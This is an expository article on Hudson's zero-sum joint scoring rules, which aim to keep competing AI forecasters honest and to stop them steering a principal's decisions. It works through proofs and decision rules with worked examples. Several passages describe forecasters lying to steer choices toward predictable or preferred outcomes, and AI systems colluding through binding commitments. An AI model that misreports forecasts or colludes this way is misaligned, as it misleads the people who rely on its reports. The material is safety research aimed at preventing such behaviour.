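Each forecaster reports what it expects from every action. The principal reads the reports, takes one action and observes the outcome. It scores every forecaster's forecast for that action with the same strictly proper, symmetric rule s, such as the logarithmic or quadratic rule. It then pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

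Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − [sum of s(pⱼ, o) over all other forecasters j] / (n − 1)

where pᵢ is its forecast for the action the principal took and o is the outcome. Forecasts for the other actions don't enter the formula.

Hudson called the rule zero-sum in the preprint of December 2024 because the payments always add up to zero. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Hudson renamed it LSS, for "linearly zero-sum, strictly proper, and symmetric", and allowed an extra payment that depends only on what the other forecasters reported. No forecaster can change this payment through its own report, so it doesn't affect incentives, and Hudson sets it to zero in the proofs. A fixed fee for taking part would qualify, and human forecasters might insist on one, since equally accurate forecasters otherwise earn nothing on average. A bonus for a particular action would not qualify, because a forecaster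 could earn it by steering the principal towards that action.

The formula is about twenty years older than this use of it. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), Kilgour and Gerchak subtracted the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's own score. They intended it for betting among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. As *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* explains, the forecasters share a pool of rewards that the organiser sets in advance and can set at zero. Hudson subtracts the rivals' scores for a different reason, to make forecasters indifferent to the principal's choice of action.

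The payment has to depend on the size of the margin between the two scores. If the principal instead gave a prize to whoever scored higher, forecasters would exaggerate. Suppose two weather forecasters both believe that rain has a 70% chance, and one reports 0.70. The other can report 0.71 and win the prize whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* concludes more generally that a forecaster who wants to outscore a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Under Hudson's rule with logarithmic scores, the forecaster who reports 0.71 gains 0.014 if it rains and loses 0.034 if it doesn't. On average it loses about 0.0002, so it does better to report 0.70.

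### How the entropy term cancels

The expected score of any report equals G(q), the expected score of an honest forecast, minus the report's divergence from the true distribution q. Write D(p, q) for that divergence. With two forecasters, the first one's expected payment is

[G(q) − D(p₁, q)] − [G(q) − D(p₂, q)] = D(p₂, q) − D(p₁, q)

The payment is the rival's divergence minus the forecaster's own. G(q), the entropy term with its sign reversed, cancels because both forecasters are scored on the same outcome. That term gave a single forecaster its reason to prefer predictable outcomes.

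With more forecasters, each one's expected payment is the others' average divergence from the true probability minus its own. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and three forecasters report 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Measured by squared error, their divergences are 0, 0.01 and 0.04, and their expected payments are 0.025, 0.010 and −0.035.

In the intensive care unit, a lone forecaster preferred the hospital to withhold extra care, because the result was then easier to predict. Two honest forecasters each have an expected squared error of 0.16 if the hospital gives the care and 0.09 if it doesn't. Because their errors are equal, the joint rule pays both of them zero either way, and neither gains from the extra deaths that withholding care would cause.

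The cancellation also solves a problem that arose with paying for accuracy alone. Boeken and colleagues needed at least two outcomes under the same forecast to estimate a divergence, because (p − q)² contains q². The difference between two divergences has no such term:

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)² = p₂² − p₁² − 2q(p₂ − p₁)

A principal with two forecasters can therefore pay for relative accuracy after a single decision. If the forecasters agree, each receives zero whatever happens, so luck doesn't affect their payments.

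Forecasters with equal knowledge cannot profit by making the world harder to predict in the hope that their rivals will do badly. When a reader raised this possibility under Hudson's forum post on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* (2024), Hudson replied that unpredictability hurts all the forecasters equally and so also cancels. If the hospital had a third option under which half the patients died, two honest forecasters would each have an expected squared error of 0.25, and each would again receive zero. A forecaster profits only if its report is more accurate than its rival's, and a rival that knows the true probabilities can report them accurately however close they are to one half. This argument does not hold when the forecasters have unequal knowledge.

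### What the main theorem assumes

Hudson's main theorem concerns a principal with at least two forecasters, all of whom know the true distribution of outcomes under every action. Each forecaster chooses the report with the highest expected score, taking the others' reports as given. A set of reports is an equilibrium if no forecaster can raise its expected score by changing its own report alone. (The formula printed in both papers uses "at least as high" where this definition needs "higher".)

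The principal follows an optimistic decision rule. It judges each action only by the most favourable forecast it received for that action, then takes the action that looks best. If one forecaster gives an operation a 60% chance of success and another gives it 80%, the principal treats the chance as 80%. The published paper calls this property "independent from suboptimal alternatives", or ISA.

The principal must be able to rank any two distributions of outcomes consistently, with a fixed way of breaking ties, but it doesn't have to assign numerical values. For example, a hospital could rule out operations with more than a 5% chance of death whenever a safer one was available, then choose the one with the highest chance of full recovery. The forecasts must also affect the outcome only through the action the principal chooses. If the principal uses the logarithmic rule, it should also forbid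 forecasts of exactly 0, because two forecasters who both ruled out what then happened would each score minus infinity, and the difference between their scores would be undefined.

Under these conditions, the joint scoring rule and the optimistic decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper. Honest reporting by every forecaster is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and every forecaster reports honestly about that action. No forecaster has an incentive to lie about the other actions.

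The theorem avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, which covered a single forecaster with a symmetric rule. The principal also learns more than it could by paying one expert according to results. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that such an expert can have a strict incentive to report the best action and its expected utility, but nothing more. Under the joint rule, the forecasters have a strict incentive to report the whole distribution of outcomes for the best action.

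### The two-action example with two forecasters

In Othman and Sandholm's example, outcome 1 has a 0.5 chance under action 1 and a 0.25 chance under action 2, and a lone forecaster gains by reporting 0.2 for action 1. The table gives the expected payments, based on logarithmic scores, when forecasters A and B compete under the joint rule. Each pair of figures is the reported chance of outcome 1 under action 1, then under action 2.

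| A's report | B's report | Action taken | A's payment | B's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.25 | 2 | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If A alone understates action 1, the principal relies on B's forecast of 0.5 and still takes action 1. A is then scored on its false forecast and loses 0.223. If A alone overstates action 2, the principal believes it and takes action 2. A has then steered the principal, but it loses 0.253 because its forecast for the chosen action was false.

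If both forecasters understate action 1, the principal takes the wrong action and neither forecaster loses anything. But the lie isn't stable, because either forecaster can gain by reporting 0.5 for action 1 instead. The principal then takes action 1, and the forecaster who told the truth gains 0.223 at the other's expense. Similarly, if both overstate action 2 as 0.6, either can correct its figure to 0.25. The principal still takes action 2, because it goes by the other forecaster's 0.6, and the forecaster who made the correction gains 0.253.

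Adding a second forecaster would not have helped without a change to the scoring rule. If the principal gave each forecaster an ordinary logarithmic score, both would receive −0.562 by understating action 1 together. If only one told the truth, the principal would take action 1 and the truthful forecaster would receive −0.693, so both would keep lying. Subtracting the rival's score from each forecaster's own makes telling the truth the better choice for that forecaster.

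The optimistic decision rule matters too. Suppose the principal instead judged each action by its least favourable forecast, and both forecasters had reported 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. Neither could then get the principal to take action 1 just by telling the truth. To expose the other's lie, a forecaster would also have to understate action 2, for instance by reporting 0.1. Under the optimistic rule, telling the truth is enough. Another decision rule can replace the optimistic one only if it also lets some forecaster gain by exposing a harmful lie.

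### The proof

Hudson begins with a lemma that every forecaster's expected payment is zero in any equilibrium. A forecaster's expected payment is the others' average divergence minus its own. If it reports honestly about every action, its own divergence is zero whichever action the principal takes, so its expected payment can't be negative. Every forecaster has this option, so none expects less than zero in equilibrium. The payments add up to zero, so none can expect more either.

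The lemma gives a simple test. If some forecaster could get a positive expected payment by changing its report, the reports aren't an equilibrium.

Honesty by everyone is also an equilibrium. When all the others are honest, their divergence is zero under every action, so a forecaster that departs from the truth can receive at most zero, which is what it gets by being honest. This holds however the principal chooses, even for the principal with an odd threshold, for which ordinary scoring rules failed. The rest of the proof uses the optimistic decision rule to eliminate every equilibrium in which the principal takes the wrong action.

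Suppose some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The principal takes the action with the most favourable forecast, so it must take one that somebody has exaggerated. Any other forecaster can report honestly about that action without changing the principal's choice, because the principal still relies on the exaggerated forecast. The honest forecaster has no divergence and the exaggerator has some, so the honest one's expected payment is positive. By the lemma, these reports can't be an equilibrium. The last row of the table is an example.

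Now suppose some forecaster makes the best action look worse than it is. The previous step ruled out any forecast more favourable than the truth about the best action, so if another forecaster reports that truth, the principal will take the best action. The outcome then tests the understated forecast, and the truthful forecaster again expects a positive payment. So these reports can't be an equilibrium either. This is what happened when both forecasters gave 0.2 for action 1.

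In any equilibrium, then, the best action looks exactly as good as it is, no other action looks better, and the principal takes the best one. With three or more outcomes, a false forecast could still make that action look as good as it is, for example by overstating both the chance of full recovery and the chance of death. But a forecaster could correct such a forecast without changing the principal's choice, and its divergence would fall to zero. Every forecaster is therefore honest about the action the principal takes.

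The proof is sound and needs little mathematics, but it depends heavily on the assumption of shared knowledge. An honest forecaster is guaranteed an expected payment of at least zero because its report is exactly right. A forecaster that honestly reported a mistaken belief could have a negative expected payment, and it might then prefer the principal to take an action it understood better.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

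The joint rule removes only the interest in the decision that scoring gives a forecaster. According to a comment under *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a forecaster may also have preferences about the world, and zero-sum payments don't eliminate them.

They do penalize a forecaster for acting on those preferences. In the two-action example, suppose A wants the principal to take action 2, and B is honest. A must report a chance slightly above 0.5 for action 2, when the true chance is 0.25, which reduces its payment by about 0.131. A will lie if getting action 2 is worth more to it than that. The principal could raise the loss to 1.31 by multiplying all the payments by ten, but this deters A only if A cares about its payments.

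If both forecasters want the principal to take action 2, they can bring that about more easily. Each reports a chance just below 0.25 for action 1, and neither loses anything, because both give the same correct forecast for action 2. Either could gain about 0.144 by telling the truth about action 1, but the principal would then take action 1. If action 2 is worth more than 0.144 to each of them, the shared lie is an equilibrium.

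The scores alone give forecasters no reason to collude, since there is never any money to share. A group can't take money from an honest outsider either, because the outsider's expected payment is never below zero. But lying together costs them nothing, so collusion needs only a small outside motive and a way to keep each member to the agreement. Two AI systems might be able to enforce such an agreement if they could make binding commitments or expected to face each other in many later decisions. The theorem excludes collusion by assuming that each forecaster treats the others' reports as fixed.

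### An alternative use of two forecasters

A principal with two well-informed forecasters could divide the work between them. The first recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting benefit, so it earns most by recommending the best action. After the choice is settled, the second forecasts the action's outcome and receives an ordinary proper score. It can't steer the choice, and it does best by reporting honestly. This arrangement also works if the two have different beliefs.

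The disadvantage of paying an adviser by results is that the principal must put a value on the outcome, and a very capable adviser might exploit that valuation. Under the joint rule, the principal picks the forecast it prefers, and no forecaster's payment depends on how much the principal likes the result.

The difference is smaller when the forecasts are very long, because a principal choosing between two huge distributions of outcomes may overlook something important, just as it might when writing a utility function. But an honest forecast would at least contain what the principal overlooked, and the forecasters gain nothing by hiding it. The joint rule also works for principals whose preferences don't fit any expected-utility formula, such as the hospital with the 5% limit.

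### Whether any other rule would work

Besides the main theorem, Hudson gives a uniqueness theorem. The published version is that a symmetric scoring rule must be an LSS rule if some decision rule can make it quasi-strictly proper, whatever consistent preferences the principal has.

An example shows why the entropy term has to cancel completely. Suppose the principal subtracts only 80% of the rival's logarithmic score. The true chances of success are 0.30 under action 1 and 0.29 under action 2, but both forecasters report 0.28 for action 1 and 0.29 for action 2, so the principal wrongly takes action 2. A forecaster that corrected its figure for action 1 would gain about 0.0008 from its rival's inaccuracy. But the principal would then take action 1, whose outcome is less predictable, and the remaining 20% of the entropy term would lower the forecaster's score by about 0.0017, so neither forecaster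 makes the correction. If the principal subtracted the rival's full score, the correction would raise the forecaster's score by about 0.001, with no loss from the entropy term.

The harm in this case is only one percentage point of success. But a similar case exists for any share below 100%, because the divergence that exposes a lie shrinks with the square of the error, while the difference in predictability between the actions shrinks only in proportion to the distance between them.

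The versions of the theorem differ in one condition. The preprint states it for any symmetric pair of scoring and decision rules that is quasi-strictly proper. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* adds that an honest report about whichever action the principal takes must have the strictly highest expected score. It explains that without this condition, one could alter a zero-sum rule to behave unusually outside equilibrium. In the published paper, Hudson included the condition in the definition of quasi-strict properness for several forecasters.

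The condition is necessary. Suppose two forecasters compete on squared error, and whenever they disagree each also pays a fee equal to a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. The payments no longer add up to zero, but the proof of the main theorem still holds for yes-or-no outcomes, because the gain from correcting a rival's lie is always larger than the fee. The preprint's version of the uniqueness theorem is therefore false. The published condition excludes this rule, under which an honest report does not always have the highest expected payment. If the true chance is 0.5 and the rival reports 0.2, an honest report has an expected payment of 0.0675, while reporting 0.44, closer to the rival's forecast, reduces the fee and raises the expected payment to 0.072.

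Even the published version seems slightly too strong, unless its proof uses an assumption that the paper's definitions leave out. Suppose the principal multiplies each forecaster's payment by a factor that depends only on the rival's forecast, such as 1 plus the probability the rival gives to the outcome it considers more likely. A forecaster can't change its own factor, so honesty remains its best policy for any action the principal takes. Honest forecasters who agree still receive zero, and a forecaster still gains by exposing a lie. All the steps of the main proof work for two forecasters. But when A reports 0.2 for action 1 and B honestly reports 0.5, A loses 0.335 and B gains 0.402, so the rule isn't zero-sum and doesn't have the LSS form.

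Such variants are not a practical reason to reject Hudson's formula. In the example above, the principal pays out 0.067 on average, and two forecasters that shared their earnings could collect it repeatedly by taking turns to lie. Under the simple zero-sum rule, their payments would always sum to zero. One part of the uniqueness result still holds for the variants: honest forecasters who agree with each other must have the same expected payment however predictable the outcome is. An ordinary symmetric score paid to each forecaster separately can't meet that requirement.

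The theorem also doesn't cover several earlier proposals. One uses asymmetric rules, which encode the principal's values. Another has the principal choose at random and adjust the scores to match. A third bases payments on repeated outcomes of the same forecast.

### Whether such incentives could arise by accident

Hudson concludes from the uniqueness theorem that incentives for honesty are "unlikely to arise accidentally or by default" ("highly unlikely" in the preprint), and that developers must build in an LSS rule deliberately. This is persuasive for a system that maximises an ordinary prediction score, because developers normally score each model's forecasts separately, using rules such as cross-entropy loss, which leaves the whole entropy term in place.

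The theorem doesn't establish how likely any incentive is to arise. Relative rewards are common. A company that compares several forecasting models on the same questions and keeps the best already rewards them for beating one another. But it usually rewards the highest rank regardless of the margin, which encourages exaggeration, as with the forecaster who reported 0.71 to win a prize. This kind of competition could weaken the incentive to make events predictable while creating a different reason to misreport.

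An AI system might also forecast honestly without an incentive to do so. Ordinary supervised learning treats the outcome as given, so it could produce an honest model even with a scoring rule that would reward steering. Hudson's inference applies to a forecaster that searches for the report with the highest expected score. Whether training produces such forecasters is an empirical question.

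## Choosing the action: decision rules, untaken actions and unconditional forecasts

In Hudson's main theorem, the principal judges each action only by its most favourable forecast. This optimistic rule lets a forecaster profit by exposing a harmful lie, and Hudson finds three other rules that do the same. The principal can average the forecasts for each action, trust one forecaster picked at random, or deliberately take an action on which the forecasters disagree.

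The table applies all four rules to the standard example, in which the chance of success is 0.50 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. Each pair of figures is a forecaster's report for action 1, then for action 2. The last four columns show the action the principal takes under each rule.

| A's report | B's report | Optimistic | Average | Random forecaster | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
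| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 if A, 2 if B | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 2 if A, 1 if B | 2 |
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The optimistic rule works for any number of forecasters and any consistent preferences, but a principal may find it hard to follow. In the third row, one forecaster gives action 2 a 60% chance and the other gives it 25%, and the principal has to act as if 60% were right. Hudson doubts that a principal would ignore half the information. In equilibrium the forecasters agree about the chosen action, so such disagreement should be rare. But they stay honest only because they expect the principal to follow the rule if they do disagree. That expectation would be more reasonable if software made the choice.

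Small errors usually do little harm under this rule. If no forecast is off by more than 0.02, the action the principal takes is at most 0.04 less likely to succeed than the best one. The principal will tend to be too optimistic, though, because it uses the highest of several forecasts for each action. Small errors are more serious under a strict cut-off. A hospital that avoids operations with more than a 5% chance of death might reject the best operation because a forecaster reported 5.1% when the true risk was 4.9%.

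### Averaging the forecasts

A principal who receives conflicting forecasts might well average them, which uses every report. Hudson proves that averaging works with two forecasters if the principal's preferences satisfy a condition called Independence. This condition means that if the principal prefers distribution a to distribution b, it also prefers a mixture of a and any third distribution c to a mixture of b and c in the same proportions.

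Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this condition. So does a hospital that always minimises the chance of death and considers recovery only to break ties. The hospital with the 5% limit does not. Suppose operation A has a 4% chance of death and a 90% chance of full recovery, while operation B has chances of 1% and 80%. The hospital chooses A. If it averages each forecast with another that gives an 8% chance of death, the chances of death become 6% for A and 4.5% for B, so it chooses B.

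With two forecasters, either one can always overcome the other's lie. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.9 under action 1 and 0.6 under action 2, but B reports 0.05 and 0.6. If A reports truthfully on both actions, the averages are 0.475 and 0.6, and the principal takes action 2. But A can report 0.9 for action 1 and copy B's 0.05 for action 2. The averages are then 0.475 and 0.325, so the principal takes action 1, and A gains about 2.4 under the logarithmic rule. Both averages now include 0.05, so by Independence the choice depends only on how A's 0.9 compares with B's 0.6.

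If B instead makes some action look better than the best action really is, A can find the action that looks best in B's report and submit that action's true outcome distribution as the forecast for every action. The principal then takes that action, and A's forecast for it is accurate. A sometimes has to lie about a rejected action to expose B's misreport, but the rejected action is never taken, so there is no outcome to check the lie against.

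With three forecasters, one of them may be unable to move the average enough to change the principal's decision. Suppose all three report 0.05 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2 in the same case. Even if one of them switches to 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, the averages are 0.37 and 0.40, and the principal still takes action 2. All three original reports are honest about action 2, so each forecaster expects a payment of zero and can't do better by changing its report alone. The principal gets a 60% chance of success, when action 1 would have given it 90%.

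Two of the three could fix this together by telling the truth, which would raise the average for action 1 to 0.617. Each would gain about 1.2 at the third's expense. In the preprint, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate in this way. But a principal might not want forecasters that can coordinate, because they could also collude. None of the other guarantees requires more than two forecasters, so a principal who wants to average can use two.

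The preprint also proposes that the principal average all the forecasts most of the time and occasionally leave out one forecaster at random. It states that this works for any number of forecasters, but as described it fails with four. If all four report 0.05 and 0.6, leaving one out produces the three-forecaster case above, in which no forecaster can get the principal to take action 1. Hudson left this rule out of the published paper. The rule would work if the principal occasionally trusted a single random forecaster instead of leaving one out, because any forecaster could then expose a shared lie by reporting honestly on every action.

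### Trusting one forecaster, or seeking disagreement

The principal can also pick a forecaster at random each time and take the action that looks best in that forecaster's report. This works for any number of forecasters and doesn't require Independence. Suppose A and B both report 0.20 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. If A corrects its forecast for action 1 to 0.50, the principal takes action 1 whenever it picks A, and A gains 0.223. When the principal picks B, it takes action 2, for which both forecasts are accurate, and A loses nothing. In equilibrium the best action looks best in every report, so the principal always takes it.

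Small errors do no more harm than under the optimistic rule. The incentive to correct a shared lie is weaker when there are many forecasters, because the principal is less likely to pick the honest one. With ten forecasters, a forecaster would gain only 0.022 on average from making the correction above. The principal must also be willing to follow the forecaster it picked even if all the others disagree.

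The fourth rule offers the strongest guarantee, because its only equilibrium is for every forecaster to be honest about every action, including the ones the principal rejects. Under this rule, the principal takes an action the forecasters disagree about if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Suppose a forecaster lies about some action. A rival that is honest about every action will disagree with it, so the principal must take an action on which the reports differ. The rival is right about that action and another forecaster is wrong, so the rival's expected payment is positive. Expected payments in equilibrium are always zero, so the lie can't be part of an equilibrium.

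Hudson warns that this proof depends heavily on every forecaster knowing the exact truth. In the last row of the table, one forecaster is off by 0.01 about action 2, so the principal takes action 2 and halves its chance of success. In the intensive care unit, two forecasters might agree that 20% of patients will die with extra care, while one reports 90% without it and the other 91%. The hospital would then have to withhold the care because of that one-point disagreement. No hospital would do this, so forecasters who knew that would have no reason to believe the threat to withhold it.

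For a principal whose preferences satisfy Independence, averaging two forecasts is the easiest of the four rules to follow. It also makes the optimistic rule safer. If a principal promises to be optimistic but then averages two conflicting forecasts, they are still using a rule that works. With three or more forecasters, averaging despite the promise could remove the guarantee.

### Limits on lies about rejected actions

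Under the optimistic rule, a forecaster can lie about an action the principal rejects, but if the lie is large enough, a rival can profit by getting the principal to take that action.

Suppose both forecasters honestly report 0.50 for action 1, and A reports 0.10 for action 2 when the truth is 0.25. B could get the principal to take action 2 by reporting 0.51 for it, but that forecast would be less accurate than A's under the logarithmic rule, and B would lose 0.049. B therefore has no incentive to counter A's lie this way. If A reports 0.01 instead, B gains 0.455 by reporting 0.51, so A's lie would be countered. A can report as low as about 0.08 for action 2 before B gains by countering it.

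The quadratic rule penalises extreme forecasts less. A could report that action 2 has no chance of success, with a squared error of 0.0625. To get the principal to take action 2, B would have to report more than 0.50, which has a slightly larger error, so B has no incentive to correct even this most extreme understatement.

The limit is tightest for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. If the true chance under action 2 were 0.49, B could get the principal to take it with only a slight exaggeration, and no report below about 0.48 would be sustainable under the logarithmic rule. For much worse actions there is almost no limit. In the intensive care unit, where 10% of patients survive without extra care, a forecaster could report 0.1%. To expose this, a rival would have to claim that more than 80% survive without extra care, and its penalty for that claim would be far larger than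 the forecaster's penalty for reporting 0.1%.

Very valuable outcomes tighten the limit for a principal who maximises expected utility. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a third outcome is worth 100 but has a negligible chance of happening. B can now make action 2 look best by giving this outcome a probability of about 0.25% and leaving the rest of its forecast almost accurate. B therefore loses much less by exposing a lie, so only reports between about 0.22 and 0.28 for action 2 survive. A forecaster that wants action 2 for reasons of its own would also lose less by steering the principal towards it, about 0.0025 against an honest rival, compared with 0.131 without the third outcome.

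Averaging can limit these lies more tightly, because a rival can also lower the average for the best action. When A reports 0.10 for action 2, the lie that survived under the optimistic rule, B can report 0.01 for action 1 and 0.42 for action 2, making the averages 0.255 and 0.26. A's lie then fails, because the principal takes action 2 and B gains about 0.029.

### Randomising only among acceptable actions

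A principal who wants reliable forecasts for some rejected actions can give those actions a small chance of selection. With one forecaster, Chen and colleagues needed every action, however terrible, to have some chance of selection. Hudson shows that with two or more forecasters, the principal can randomize only among actions it finds acceptable.

Suppose three treatments succeed in 60%, 50% and 2% of cases. In 98% of cases, the hospital gives the treatment with the highest forecast success rate. Otherwise it picks at random from the remaining treatments whose forecast success rate is at least half that of the best. With honest forecasts, it will use the second treatment in 2% of cases and never use the third. The overall success rate falls only from 60% to 59.8%.

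A single forecaster could remove the second treatment from the lottery with a false forecast, but under the joint rule a rival can bring it back. If both forecasters report 10% for the second treatment, either can correct its own forecast to 50%. The hospital then uses that treatment 2% of the time, and the honest forecaster gains 0.511 each time, or about 0.010 per decision.

Hudson's theorem covers optimistic rules that meet three conditions:

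1. A more favourable forecast for an action never takes away that action's chance of selection. A principal who discarded any forecast that looked too good to be true would break this condition.
2. A less favourable forecast for one action never takes away another action's chance. A principal who cancelled every experimental treatment after one alarming forecast would break it.
3. If an action has no chance of selection either before or after a forecaster changes its forecast, the change leaves the other actions' probabilities as they were. Once the principal has ruled an action out, it doesn't matter how bad the action looks.

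Under the first two conditions, every forecaster's expected payment is zero for each action that might be taken, and all the forecasts for those actions are honest. Without them, a forecaster might expect to lose on one possible action and make up the loss on another, so that its average payment was still zero. With all three conditions, the principal in any equilibrium chooses each action with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth.

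The principal doesn't have to divide scores by the probability of the chosen action, which Chen and colleagues' method requires. When all forecasters are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever action is chosen, so none of them gains by changing the probabilities of the actions. The principal therefore doesn't need to know exactly how likely it was to choose each action. But lying about a rarely chosen action still lowers a forecaster's average score very little, so an AI system would need a lot of training data to learn not to do it.

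Restricting the lottery also doesn't protect the principal from mistakes that all the forecasters share. If every forecaster wrongly believes that a catastrophic action is acceptable, the principal may take it.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a way to test every forecast without a lottery. People report their beliefs simultaneously, without knowing what the others will say. Under certain technical conditions, each of them must consider it possible that the others' reports will lead to any of the decisions. This uncertainty gives them a reason to be honest about every decision, even though the principal decides by a fixed rule. The forecasters in Hudson's main theorem don't have this uncertainty, because they all know the truth and can predict one another's reports.

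Honest forecasts for rejected actions matter most when the principal uses them to train another system. Hudson's example is an AI system that proposes several actions and learns from ratings of their consequences. People can compare several answers to the same question if the system only writes text, but a system that acts in the physical world can take only one action, so its developers have to rate the others by their forecast outcomes. If they had relied on the report of 0.10 for action 2, the system would have learned that the action was much worse than it is. With a single forecaster rewarded for accuracy, the system could learn to propose predictable actions instead of good ones. Under the partial lottery, the developers get honest forecasts for every action they would consider taking. They learn only that the other actions are unacceptable, which may be enough to teach a system to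 avoid them.

### Joint scoring without a list of actions

Sometimes a principal wants a single forecast of what will happen rather than one for each action. Hudson has also analyzed joint scoring for this case. One designated forecaster goes first, and the principal publishes its forecast. The others see it and then submit their own, which stay secret until the outcome is known.

Suppose A is the designated forecaster in the crowdfunding case and publishes 0.9, as a lone forecaster would. The true probability becomes 0.82, and B, who knows how people respond, submits 0.82. Under squared-error scoring, A expects to lose 0.0064. If A publishes 0.8, B also submits 0.8 and A loses nothing.

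More generally, once A has published p, the others report the resulting probability f(p). A's expected payment is minus the divergence between p and f(p), so it is zero at a fixed point and negative everywhere else. If a fixed point exists, A therefore reports one, and the others report the same one.

If no fixed point exists, A can't avoid a loss. In the epidemic where policymakers impose distancing after any forecast above one half, A does best under the quadratic rule by publishing exactly 0.5. Policymakers then do nothing, so the outbreak is certain. B correctly submits 1, but nobody sees B's forecast until it is too late to act.

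Honest reporting can fail if the forecasters don't know in advance whose report the principal will publish. Suppose they all report at once and the principal publishes one report at random. In the bank-run example, 0.1 is the best fixed point for depositors. But if A and B both plan to report 0.1, A can gain by switching to 0.8. If the principal publishes A's report, the probability of a run rises to 0.821, and A beats B by 0.519 in squared error. If it publishes B's report, the probability stays at 0.1 and A loses by 0.49. On average A gains about 0.015. The other two fixed points, 0.6 and 0.9, fail in a similar way, so none of the three honest forecasts is stable. Hudson proves that for every fixed point other than equal probabilities for all outcomes, some continuous response function makes it unstable under random publication.

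Designating one forecaster solves this problem but doesn't protect the principal from bad fixed points. As with payment for accuracy alone, A expects the same payment from all three fixed points in the bank-run case. It therefore loses nothing by acting on a preference of its own, whereas steering a choice between listed actions against an honest rival reduced a forecaster's expected payment. A can choose the fixed point with a 90% chance of a run, and its rivals will confirm the forecast.

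A bad outcome can still be a fixed point when the principal tries to prevent it after being warned, because the principal's response may be what makes the forecast accurate. *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of forecasts that a person is at high risk of unemployment, which can seem accurate because they become self-fulfilling. For instance, if an employment office spent less on helping people with a poor forecast, more of them would stay out of work. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* warns that a record of true predictions seems to be a reason to trust a forecaster even when nobody can explain its success, and argues that predictions that make themselves true can still be at fault.

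Hudson regards joint scoring of unconditional forecasts as a second-best solution. It removes the incentive to make the world more predictable, and people may be more likely to adopt it because it is closer to how they get forecasts now. But a principal that can list its possible actions would do better to ask about each one. In the earlier example, where an operation raises the chance of survival from 20% to 60%, a hospital that asked about both options under the joint rule would choose to operate.

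## When the forecasters have different beliefs, or are copies of one model

Hudson's main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true distribution of outcomes under every action. If one forecaster knows less, its honest forecasts will be less accurate for some actions than for others. The joint rule rewards relative accuracy, so the better-informed forecaster gets a higher score when the principal takes an action that its rival misjudges.

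### When one forecaster knows more

In Hudson's simplest case, the rival has no information and gives every outcome the same probability under every action. With two outcomes, the rival's logarithmic score is always −0.693. Subtracting this constant from the better-informed forecaster's score doesn't change its incentives, so it prefers predictable actions just as a lone forecaster would.

In the standard example, outcome 1 has a 0.5 chance under action 1 and a 0.25 chance under action 2. Suppose A knows these probabilities, B knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both actions, and the principal averages their forecasts.

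| A's report | Average for action 1 | Average for action 2 | Action taken | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.131 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2 | −0.122 |

If A is honest, the principal takes action 1. B's guess of 0.5 happens to be right for that action, so A earns nothing. If A instead reports 0.2 for action 1, the principal takes action 2, and A gains because it is right about that action and B is wrong. The same lie benefited a lone forecaster, and it again halves the principal's chance of success. A would still lose if it steered the principal by exaggerating action 2's chance of success.

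A better-informed forecaster may prefer an unpredictable outcome. Suppose the intensive care unit has a new treatment under which half the patients die. A knows this, but B relies on old records and forecasts that 10% will die. Both know that 20% die with extra care. Under the optimistic rule, the hospital believes B and chooses the new treatment. A reports the true figure and beats B by 0.16 on average, measured by squared error. A could get the hospital to choose extra care by claiming that only 9% of those patients die, but it would then lose to B by 0.012 on average. When forecasters have equal knowledge, unpredictability hurts them equally, so it doesn't change the difference between their scores. Here A gains from the unpredictable outcome because B is wrongly confident that patients will survive.

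Even the forecast for the chosen action can be false. In an example from Hudson's early work on the rule, two systems predict how a viewer will rate films, and one of them always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. To put numbers on this, suppose the viewer has a 60% chance of enjoying *Pulp Fiction* and an 80% chance of enjoying another film. The weaker system forecasts 0% for *Pulp Fiction* and 80% for the other film. If the better system is honest, the service recommends the other film and both systems earn zero. If the better system instead forecasts 81% for *Pulp Fiction*, an optimistic service recommends that film. The better system's squared error is then 0.044 and its rival's is 0.36, so it gains 0.316 by exaggerating.

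If the weaker system accounted for its own weakness, it would have an incentive to steer the service away from *Pulp Fiction*. But under the optimistic rule, it can't make a film look worse than its rival's forecast does. It could only steer the service by making another film look better, which would reduce its accuracy.

### When the difference is small

Hudson hopes that models of similar ability will end up with similar beliefs. Each would then find it hard to guess where the other was weaker, and would gain little by guessing correctly, so it might expect to lose more than it gained by manipulating. Training the models together could also help, since competition would push each to catch up wherever it was weaker. Hudson sees this as a stop-gap and doesn't expect it to work for sufficiently powerful models.

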